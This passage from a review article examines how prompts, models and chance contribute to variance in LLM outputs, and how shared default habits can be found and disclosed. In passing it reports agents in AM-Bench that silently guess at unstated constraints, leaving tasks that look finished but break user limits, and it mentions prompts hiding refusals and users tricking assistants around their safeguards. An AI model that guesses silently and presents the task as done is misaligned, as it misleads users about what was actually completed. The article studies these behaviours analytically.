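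The persona prompt may have raised originality by making the lists shorter, since a model that stops early may leave out its more ordinary ideas. Shortening the lists can't be the only way to raise originality, because the prompt about being bold and weird raised it by almost the same amount and left the average number of ideas at 55.4.

Most of these models were fairly consistent from run to run, so the 33.70% for repeated runs doesn't describe a typical model either. Judging by the published standard deviations, GPT 5.1 alone contributed about 61% of the run-to-run variance in the number of ideas, and the two Qwen models contributed another 32%. With the basic request, the standard deviation was 132 ideas for GPT 5.1 and 1.5 for Mistral Nemo.

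One of the two Qwen models is a reasoning variant of the other, so comparing them also partly shows what contributes to the model component. The reasoning variant was slightly more original (3.64 against 3.52) and listed 38% fewer ideas. Prompting the models to think step by step did not have the same effect on originality, which averaged 3.46, slightly below the average for the basic request.

### No titles or colons

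Another prompt asked for each idea in a single sentence with "no titles or colons". Of the resulting ideas, 99.99% contained no colon, but the share that appeared only once in the dataset was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic request. Common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared more than 100 times in identical wording.

In this example, the instruction had the intended effect on the attribute it named but also changed another that the user never mentioned. In a variance study that measured only colons, the instruction would have appeared completely successful.

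Haase and colleagues also argue that restricting the format restricted the range of ideas. The uniqueness figure is based on comparing strings of text, so it can't establish this by itself. Two models might both generate the idea of a greenhouse, one under the title "Desert in a bottle" and the other under "Windowsill jungle". Removing the titles could make the two entries identical without changing the ideas.

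They also report that this prompt systematically reduced the number of ideas, but GPT 5.1, GPT 5.2 and the non-reasoning Qwen model caused nearly all of the drop in the average, from 57.6 to 46.3. Seven of the 12 models listed at least as many ideas as before, and Gemini's count rose from 13 to 18.

### Separating the instruction from its wording

Kunievsky and Evans separated the variance due to new requests from the variance due to rewordings, which the bottle experiment combines in one component. They had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, on transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. They paired each question with twelve instructions, each worded ten ways, and ran every combination 25 times on each of five open models. The main text mentions 24 questions, but the appendix specifies 24 for each of the five topics, or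 120 in all. Only 120 fits the total of 1,772,492 responses.

Differences between instructions accounted for about 20% of the variance in the outputs of the two small Llama models (3B and 8B) and about 50% in the three larger models (Llama 70B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B). The share was about the same for Gemma 12B as for Llama 70B, so size alone doesn't determine it. The two families also differ in how they were trained, and the study can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

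Individual questions varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Model and question | Instruction | Wording | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B: bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at different times | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Llama 70B: average daily waiting time, in different settings | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma 27B: monthly hours a city department spends on various tasks | 16% | 69% | 14% |

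In the first case, the model gave much the same spread of answers whether the question was about mornings, evenings or weekends. In the third, some paraphrases of a question about event coordination produced estimates near 40 hours, some produced 60 to 80, and others often produced more than 100. The question may itself be ambiguous, because 40 hours could describe one employee and several hundred the whole department. If so, a paraphrase could favour one meaning without anyone noticing, and part of the 69% would come from the instruction.

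The average wording share across the five models is also uncertain. It is 15.7% in one robustness check and 26.6% in another that appears to use the same statistical model, and the accompanying text doesn't explain the difference. The instruction share is nearly the same in both checks (38.5% and 39.2%), so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between small and large models.

Kunievsky and Evans also tested loan decisions with their entropy method. They treated the applicant's profile as the instruction and varied the wording by paraphrasing the bank's prompt. The small Llama models often gave different answers for the same applicant even when the wording stayed the same. Llama 70B's answers depended strongly on the profile but also noticeably on the paraphrase, so an applicant's result could depend partly on how a bank employee had phrased the policy.

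### Two summary indices

Kunievsky and Evans condense the three shares into two indices. If $I$ is the instruction share and $W$ the wording share, the first index, the Meaningful Variability Share, is

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{I}{I+W}$$

One index measures how much of the variance explained by the request comes from the request's meaning. The small Llama models scored higher on this index than the larger models, although they responded less to instructions.

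The formula leaves out the residual, which explains the odd result. Suppose that for one model the instruction explains 2% of the variance, wording explains 0.5% and chance (the residual) explains 97.5%. The user's request makes almost no difference to what this model produces, but its MVS is 2/2.5, or 80%. A second model with shares of 50%, 20% and 30% would rank lower, with an MVS of 71%, even though the instruction affects its output far more.

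The second index, the Intent Comprehension Index, is the harmonic mean of MVS and the instruction share. This kind of average is low if either number is low. The formula simplifies to

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{2\,I}{1+I+W}$$

so the first model scores 0.04 and the second 0.59. That fixes the ranking, but the index adds little to the instruction share. With an instruction share of 50%, raising the wording share from zero to 20% only lowers the index from 0.67 to 0.59. A reader learns more from the three original shares.

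*The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, divides the variation due to irrelevant features of the prompt by the sum of that variation and the variation due to the persona the model was meant to adopt. It compares whole distributions of answers instead of averages, which is an advantage when a prompt changes the spread of the answers. Like the first index, the ratio leaves out unexplained variation, so it can't show whether the persona had a strong effect.

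The larger models' answers varied less in total than the small models' did, so wording could account for a higher share of their variance even if rephrasing moved their estimates no further. For example, a wording variance of 10 is 5% of a total of 200 but 20% of a total of 50. Kunievsky and Evans interpret the higher share as a sign of overfitting to surface features of the prompt. Publishing the variances in the original units would show whether rephrasing did move the larger models' estimates further.

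### Survey answers from different personas

Researchers sometimes give language models questionnaires designed for people and use the answers to place the models on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a model's position on such a map is stable. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as happiness, trust and the importance of God. Each model answered every question with ten random seeds (numbers that control the randomness in sampling) and with 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being".

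For each model and question, they divided the noise by the spread between models:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_\text{seed}+\sigma_\text{prompt}}{\sigma_\text{models}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, and its median was 0.87. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11.

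When the NSR is 1, noise can make up less than half of the variance, because the ratio adds standard deviations rather than variances. For example, if the seed and prompt deviations are both 0.5 and the deviation between models is 1, the NSR is 1. The corresponding variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so noise is a third of their sum. Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviations as a deliberately cautious upper bound.

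Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed deviation of zero on every question because the researchers had no seed to vary and ran it at deterministic settings, so the zero does not measure how consistent Claude's answers normally are. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude gave a different answer on 25 of 29 alternative prompts than it gave on the reference prompt.

Some of the variation that the ratio counts as noise could be a reasonable response to an instruction. For example, one description made the respondent a world citizen, and a person playing that role might well express less pride in a nation when answering the question about national pride. This variation is a nuisance when studying the views a model expresses by default, but it would be evidence that the persona worked in a study of steerability.

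The 30 prompts also left the survey questions unchanged, and a question's wording can matter a good deal. Nguyen and Ahmad had earlier paraphrased one question to ask about "the role of God", which gave a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording. They had used the paraphrase to get around refusals by one model, AceGPT, and concluded that it had hidden those refusals instead of solving the problem.

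### Changes that keep the right answer the same

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or a persona, or paraphrasing the question. They then divided the variance in whether the model answered correctly into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder for the model than others, and the other comes from the model answering one version of a question correctly and another version wrongly.

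Suppose two models take a test of ten questions, each in ten versions, and both get 90% right. The first fails one question in all ten versions and passes the rest, so question difficulty explains all of its variance. The second fails each question in exactly one version, so the differences between versions explain all of its variance, and its answers, unlike the first model's, depend on the form of the question.

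The alterations accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models, and somewhat more than 25% in the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the figures also include any chance variation. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

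The alterations differed greatly in severity, so the "half of the variance" figure does not mean that ordinary rephrasing is a serious problem. By default, the typo alteration gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions, 74.4% with typos, and between 78.3% and 78.7% with paraphrases. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, was more sensitive to paraphrases and fell from 74.0% to about 69%. With milder alterations, the shares of variance would probably have been smaller.

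The largest drops may be partly due to the scoring software. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is about the score expected from guessing on questions with four or five options. The software accepted only answers inside a particular tag, so a correct answer outside the tag would have scored zero. In a programming test, the alterations split some words in two, and some models copied the split words into their code, which then failed to run although its logic was sound.

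Romanou and colleagues found that the alterations explained over half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. They attribute this to saturation, reasoning that if models can already answer most of the questions, differences in difficulty shrink and sensitivity to form accounts for more of the remaining variance. Guessing could produce the same result on hard questions, since a model's guess may change whenever the format does.

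The variance in correctness due to question difficulty doesn't measure how much users' instructions determine the output. A model that answered every question correctly would have no variance in correctness, even though its answers would change from question to question as required.

### One effect for prompt and model together

*The Dice Roll Method*, the audit of brand recommendations, reports that 83.8% of the variance lies between combinations of model and question and 16.2% between repeated runs. Three models each answered 250 questions five times, and each answer was scored by the number of brands it contained, on a logarithmic scale. The 83.8% therefore combines the effects of the question, the model and their interaction.

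Analyzing each model separately helps a little. Differences between questions account for 80% to 88% of the variance within a single model, so the models' different averages can't be the main source of the combined figure. But these analyses can't separate a question's general effect from its effect on the particular model. Because the data have a crossed structure, a reanalysis with three effects instead of one could separate them.

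The audit also illustrates how much the choice of questions matters. Google's Gemini answered five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts ten times each, and differences between versions accounted for only 6.7% of the variance. The versions differed in who the gift was for, which has no obvious bearing on how many brands an answer should mention. Five versions are also too few for a firm estimate, and the interval for the variance between them includes zero.

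These figures come from the corrected version of October 2026. The first version implied a share of about 22% for the combinations, but its numbers matched the output of a program that generates synthetic data, and the author withdrew them. In the audit, the author discloses an affiliation with a company that sells a product using the method.

### Judged usefulness and stated preferences

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026) covers a much wider range of requests than the bottle experiment. It analyses the judged utility of 22,334 responses by nine models to 497 prompts on varied topics, with five responses per combination of prompt and model. Prompts accounted for 44% of the variance in utility, models for 7.4%, the interaction between prompt and model for 24% and repeated runs for 25%.

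The 44% reflects prompts on which every model's responses scored high or every model's scored low, so it is mostly irrelevant to someone choosing a model. The interaction matters more because it reflects which model does better on which prompt. It is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so a model that scores higher on one response to a prompt may well score lower on the next. The study's predictions from the text of the prompt explained 24% of the variance in utility within each model but only 4% to 6% of the interaction, so a user can't easily tell from a request which model will handle it best.

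*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures how often models prefer one item to another under different prompts, when neither answer is right. The prompt typically accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in these win rates, and the pair of items for 3% to 43%. Since the pair of items typically explained less than half of the variance, a preference measured with a few responses to one prompt is weak evidence of a stable default.

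### Why the percentages have no common ranking

The main designs differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | 10 prompts, 12 models, 100 runs | One object, a plastic bottle | Originality; number of ideas | Prompt 36% and 4%; model 41% and 51% |
| Kunievsky and Evans | 12 instructions, 10 wordings, 25 runs per question | One model at a time; temperature of 1 | Numerical estimate | Instruction about 20% in small Llama models, about 50% in larger models |
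| Nguyen and Ahmad | 10 seeds, 30 system prompts, 12 models | Text of the survey questions; English | Survey answer | Noise exceeds the spread between models in 49 of 117 pairs |
| Romanou and colleagues | Questions and alterations to them | One model at a time; one run | Correct or incorrect | Alterations about half in most open models, over 25% in commercial ones |
| *The Dice Roll Method* | 250 questions, 3 models, 5 runs | Phrasing of each question | Number of brands | Question and model combined, 84% |
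| *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* | 497 prompts, 9 models, 5 runs | Temperature of 0.7 | Judged utility | Prompt 44%, model 7%, interaction 24% |

It would be tempting to conclude that prompts matter more for usefulness (44%) than for originality (36%), but the order reverses when the denominator changes. For a user who stays with one model, the prompt share for originality, calculated as in the cover letter example, becomes

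$$\frac{36.43+12.07}{36.43+12.07+10.56} = 82\%$$

and the same calculation for usefulness gives 73%. For the number of ideas, the share rises from 4% to 31%. Kunievsky and Evans analysed each model separately, so these figures have a more suitable denominator for comparison with theirs than the published 36%, 44% and 4% do.

The shares aren't comparable even with a common denominator, because "prompt" means something different in each study. In the bottle experiment, it refers mostly to the difference between asking for ideas and pressing for unusual ones. In the study of usefulness, it refers to the topic, and a prompt can have a large effect because it is easy to answer well. In the numerical questions, it refers to the quantity the user asks about, so the share also depends on how far apart sensible answers are.

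An idea count is exact, but scores for originality and usefulness depend on an automated scorer or a judge. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that different judges can give the same text widely different scores. None of the scores can reveal a default that all the models share.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. In Kunievsky and Evans, the small and large models answered the same questions and paraphrases and were scored the same way, so the gap between 20% and 50% reflects a difference between the models' answers. To rank models across studies, researchers would need to run the same instructions and wordings on every model and score the outputs the same way.

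## Finding defaults that show no variance

A habit that appears in every output has no variance, unlike the number of ideas in the plastic bottle experiment. It therefore adds nothing to any variance component, however much users might dislike it. It does show up in the average, but a table of variance components leaves the average out.

In a study of one model, that model's tendencies are part of the overall average, $\mu$, so the model prior cannot be a variance component. Adding models lets the researcher estimate a model component, but that component measures only how much the models differ, and any habit they share stays in $\mu$.

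### A question at the end of every reply

Suppose the four models in the cover letter study end every reply with a follow-up question, such as "Would you like me to make it shorter?" The researcher scores a reply 1 if it ends with a question and 0 if it doesn't. All 360 replies score 1, so the average is 1 and all six variance components are 0. The instruction share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

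If two of the models instead never ask a question, the four averages are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The model component rises from 0 to 0.33, which is 100% of the variance, even though the habit is half as common as before.

The researcher could also replace one of the six instructions with "Write a cover letter and do not end with a question". If all four models comply, the instruction component is 0.17 and the instruction share is 100%. If they all ignore the request, every component stays at 0. Without that instruction, the researcher can't tell from the zeros whether the models would stop ending with a question if asked.

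Nearly universal habits are also easy to misread. If 353 of the 360 replies end with a question, the total variance is only 0.019. The variance shares still add up to 100%, but they only describe what the seven exceptions have in common. Printing each attribute's average next to its variance components helps prevent this misreading.

### Identical outputs from an ambiguous request

A model can produce identical outputs even when a request has more than one reasonable meaning. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of a programming task that asked for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, without defining "maximum" for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Some tools ask the user for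 clarification only when repeated programs disagree, so they would not have asked about this task.

For 3% to 32% of tasks across three standard benchmarks, all the generated programs behaved the same way and were wrong. On MBPP, one of the three, the rate rose from about 11% to over 50% when the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, especially on hard problems, and more errors are expected when a description omits necessary information. The important result is how often the repeated programs agreed when the request allowed several readings.

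Richter and Papadakis also give a formula for how many identical outputs are enough. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that any alternative has a probability of at most $\epsilon$, a researcher needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

outputs with no exception among them. Limiting the alternative to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 outputs. Five identical outputs leave room for an alternative that appears up to 45% of the time. The cover letter design has 15 baseline letters from each model, which brings the limit down to 18%. That is enough to identify a strong tendency but not to claim that a model always does something.

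### A procedure for finding defaults

Since variance components can't reveal a shared habit, the researcher has to look for it directly:

1. List attributes that the user did not mention. Reading twenty baseline outputs will suggest many of them. Comparing the outputs with human writing helps to find omissions, such as a topic that no model ever raises, which are harder to notice.
2. Record how often each attribute appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, using several wordings and repeated runs.
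3. Ask for the opposite, again in several wordings, and measure the attribute over several turns of the conversation.
4. Compare the default with what people write and with what they want.
5. Repeat the test on other models and on later versions.

Comparing a model's default with what people write is different from comparing it with what they want. Most human cover letters are formal too, so a formal default may follow the conventions of the genre. To find out what users want, the researcher can show them two replies that differ only in the attribute and ask which they prefer. People might like a follow-up question in their first conversation but find it tiresome by the tenth.

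The third step makes it possible to classify the default. These invented figures show the percentage of replies that end with a question:

| Result | No request | First reply after "do not end with a question" | Fifth reply after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to a request | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Yields partly | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Returns later in the conversation | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Does not yield | 100% | 97% | 98% |

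The researcher should decide in advance how large a change counts as yielding, and should test each model separately, since the same habit may yield in one and not in another. The test should also cover several turns, because a study of single replies couldn't distinguish the first row from the third.

Reading the replies also helps, because counting question marks can miss offers of more help. A model told not to end with a question might instead write "Let me know if you'd like a shorter version." The score would fall to zero, but a user tired of such offers would gain very little.

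### Prompts without a topic

A request for a cover letter already determines much of the output. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used 36 prompts that name no subject, to observe models with as little instruction as possible. The prompts came in six styles and included "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and bare punctuation. All 16 models had downloadable weights, which ruled out hidden system prompts from a provider. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

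Each model generated 16,000 texts at a temperature of 1. The researchers cut off any passage where a model began repeating the same phrase, then used a language model to label the topic of the remaining text.

Model families differed in the topics they wrote about most. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's output included more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often generated multiple-choice exam questions. Difficulty also varied between families, with 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming text at an advanced or expert level, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

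Mathematics and programming were among the top five topics in all four families. A variance study would show the differences between families as a model component, but it would not show this shared tendency.

The topic preferences persisted when the researchers used other labelling models and when they split the prompts into random halves. But prompt style did affect the topics. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings led to more mathematics and programming. The 27.1% is an average over these six styles, so a different mix of styles would give a different figure.

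These preferences are weak evidence about ordinary use. When Kwon and Zou restored the chat template, the models often replied to a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." by asking what the user wanted to think through, so a chat user would rarely encounter the topics above. The preferences also don't indicate what a model is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but it isn't necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. A user would need to know whether a model that drifts towards programming also brings programming into replies about other subjects, but the study didn't test this.

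Some chat habits appeared even though no user had asked for anything. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" occurred in about 27% of the repetitive passages from GPT-OSS and 28% of those from Qwen, but in only 0.6% of those from DeepSeek.

### Defaults that models share

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models share defaults in ordinary requests. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries from real chats, with detailed results for 25 models. It measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it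 to a weaver.

High similarity between responses may only mean that they answer the same question. *Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which have a similarity of about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline of responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

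Part of the effect remains after this correction. Pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Counting the metaphors directly also shows strong concentration, although it doesn't support the two groups in the original description. Of the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with the critics, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

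Neither study has a human baseline, so neither can establish that the models are more alike than people are. Rivers are an ancient metaphor for time, and many people might choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids embeddings by asking for a single word. The study gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, as did "hammer" for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. For the prompt "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

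For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with published data on the first answers people give. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named an oak as their first tree. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of people but only 3 of 828 answers from models.

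The comparison is inexact because the people were US undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A difference from human answers also may not be a fault. When asked for a country, 66% of these students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Asking for something different made the answers only somewhat more varied. When asked to name an unusual fruit, 44 of the models gave 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and the top three fruits made up 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. By the classification above, these defaults yield partly, because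 the request moves the models off their usual answer but many of them then settle on the same replacement.

Switching to another model does little to avoid a shared default. Among models that didn't answer "ketchup" when asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers were "mustard". A user who consults three assistants may get nearly the same answer from each and take the agreement as confirmation.

Defaults also depend on the format of the reply. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) identified 144 cases where a model consistently gave an answer other than the most common one. Asking for the reply in JSON, a data format that software often requires, significantly changed 53% of them. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat but always did in JSON. A researcher who requests JSON to make scoring easier may therefore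 record defaults that chat users never encounter.

### Requirements that users leave out

People usually care more about whether a travel assistant mentions visas unprompted than about whether a model says "oak" or "elm". In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of its task's requirements, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement with and without an instruction.

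In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the test prompt left them out, so many instructions in real prompts seem to be unnecessary.

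Defaults of this kind are less reliable than stated requirements when the model changes. Across updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. An update can therefore break a working prompt that the developer hasn't changed.

Defaults seem fairly stable within a single model version. Parikh repeated 31 of the requests on 41 models after about three months, and the answers had changed little more than they would by chance. The most common answer changed in only two categories. Retesting is therefore most important when a new version comes out, though occasional checks for unannounced changes are still useful.

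Users can't solve the problem by stating every requirement. Models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt contained 19 requirements, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models are old, and newer ones probably handle longer lists, but users would still have to think of every requirement in advance.

The consequences can be worse when a model acts on the user's behalf. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on requests with missing or ambiguous information. Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with them fell by 73.0 points. Some drop in compliance was inevitable, since the agents could hardly obey a limit that nobody had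 stated. This is dangerous for the user because the task looks finished and nothing indicates that the agent guessed.

### Defaults from training and from system prompts

If the same system prompt precedes every request in a study, its effects are constant and end up in the average along with the effects of training.

Parikh traced some defaults to a stage of training, using models whose developers publish intermediate versions. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example replies. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% during fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. The version before fine-tuning never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, while the fine-tuned version picked it in 27 of 198.

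Some of that increase may only reflect the model learning to answer requests at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities the untuned models assigned to a handful of popular answers, the most common answer already ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened many existing preferences.

System prompts can change a default much faster. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes several edits to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On July 9, 2025, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar one. Users would have been talking to the same model with a different default, and might well have attributed the change to the model.

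A researcher can look for the source of a habit, such as asking follow-up questions, by sending the same requests to the chat application and to the API without a system prompt. If the habit appears only in the application, the system prompt is a likely cause, though memory features or different settings could also be responsible. If it appears in both, training is more likely. A provider might still add hidden text to API requests, so the clearest test is to run a downloadable model on one's own computer, with and without the suspected instruction.

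Most providers keep their system prompts confidential. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. Their priorities included privacy and freedom from bias. They also wanted meaningful control, but what they considered meaningful depended on which behaviour the prompt governed. People who ask for transparency in a survey may never read a published prompt, but journalists and researchers could read it for them.

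### Comparing measured defaults with published ones

Some developers publish the defaults they intend. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the spec on August 18, 2026, adding a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, among other changes.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when a user or developer has stated no preference. Defaults about tone and style should change even in response to hints, such as the way a user writes. Defaults about truthfulness and objectivity should change only if someone asks explicitly. A smaller set of hard rules, mostly about serious harm, should stay the same no matter what the user says.

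These levels affect how to interpret a "does not yield" result. If a model keeps ending its replies with questions after the user asks it to stop, that looks like a failure, since tone and style are supposed to be easy to change. Persistent refusal to help with a weapon would go in the same row, but it is the intended behaviour. A fair test of a style default should include a hint as well as a direct request, because a model that responds only to the direct request is less flexible than the Spec intends.

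The Spec is partly a target, since OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tracks this gap with a set of tests for how well models follow the document. Tests based on the Spec can show where models depart from it, but they are less likely to reveal habits that nobody wrote down. The preference for "serendipity" is probably one of these habits, since it is hard to see why a developer would want it.

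The Spec also covers the model, not the whole product, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT's system prompt contains. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders can test the resulting behaviour, but they can't check the promise directly without access to those messages.

### Useful defaults and undisclosed ones

Users need defaults. Someone who asks for a cover letter doesn't want to specify the spelling, the number of paragraphs and the closing phrase, and the results in *What Prompts Don't Say* suggest that a prompt with every detail would work worse. OpenAI argues that defaults also let people anticipate what a model will do without writing full instructions, while leaving them free to ask for something else.

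To change a default, users need to know it exists. They can easily ask a model to stop adding follow-up questions, which appear in every reply. Omissions and slanted choices of examples are much harder to object to if every assistant shares them. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for defaults that users can't notice for themselves.

Neumann and colleagues mention that keeping some system prompts private can protect proprietary methods and make safety measures harder to get around. These are good reasons to withhold the exact text of some instructions, but weaker reasons to hide the behaviour those instructions produce, which a developer can usually describe without publishing the text. For example, a provider could tell users that its assistant avoids taking sides on elections, while keeping private the wording that stops people from tricking it into taking sides.

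## Testing whether users get what they ask for

Suppose a model writes cover letters whose average length is 0.6 times the length the user requests plus 0.4 times a default of 300 words. Users who ask for 100, 200, 400 and 800 words get letters that average 180, 240, 360 and 600 words. The lengths of letters written for the same request have a standard deviation of 20 words.

The variance between the four averages is 25,875 and the variance between repeated letters is 400, so the instruction share is 25,875/26,275, or about 98%. By that measure the model is almost perfectly responsive, but its letters miss the target length for all four requests. The shortest are 80 words too long and the longest are 200 words too short.

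A model responds to an instruction if its output changes when the instruction changes, and it fulfils the instruction if the output matches what the user wanted. A variance component can show only that a model responds, because it is calculated from differences between outputs, not from their distance to a target.

A model with a higher instruction share can be worse at giving users the length they ask for. Suppose another model writes letters that average whatever length is requested, with a standard deviation of 80 words. Its instruction share is 92%, against 98% for the model with the 300-word default, but its typical miss (the root mean square error) is 80 words, against 113. Its users can also ask again and keep the letter closest to what they wanted. That wouldn't help someone who wants 800 words from the model with the default, because an 800-word letter would be ten standard deviations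 above its average.

### Recovering the slope and the default

A researcher who knows the targets can plot output length against requested length and fit a line. For the invented letters, the line is

$$\text{output} = 120 + 0.6 \times \text{request}$$

With a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 120 words, every extra 100 words requested adds 60 words to the letter. A model that always produced the requested length would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and one that ignored the request would have a slope of 0. The default is the length at which the output matches the request, 120/(1 − 0.6) = 300 words.

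A tester who only asked for 300-word letters would get 300 words on average and conclude that the model was accurate. The targets therefore need to include lengths well above and well below the default. A few letters at each length are enough. With five at each of the four lengths, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 0.565 to 0.635.

Most users have no way of knowing the line, but one who did could ask for 1,133 words to get 800. No request would bring the average down to 100, because even asking for one word would produce about 121.

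Letters written without any length request are a useful comparison for the 300 words. If they also average 300, a pull towards the default is a plausible explanation for the misses, but if they average 450, the misses have another cause. The slope may also differ above and below the default, since Miehling and colleagues found that many models were easier to steer in one direction than in the other. One line for the whole range can therefore hide a problem on one side.

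A model can also miss long targets because it loses track of how much it has written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (January 2026) reports that three small models made larger errors when estimating the length of longer texts. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at counting words than tokens, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. The fitted line has the same shape whether a model loses track of length or tends toward its usual length.

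### How recent models treat a word limit

Real models don't follow the invented line very closely. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested political questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They were studying which arguments the models emphasize, but they also recorded the length of the answers. The prompt said "Write no more than" a certain number of words, or gave no limit. These are the average word counts for six of the models, which they ran in July and August 2026:

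| Model | No limit | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 190 | 881 |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 190 | 732 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 168 | 587 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 143 | 442 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 |

The invented model writes too much when asked for a short answer. All eight real models complied on average, staying under every limit even when it was a small fraction of their usual length.

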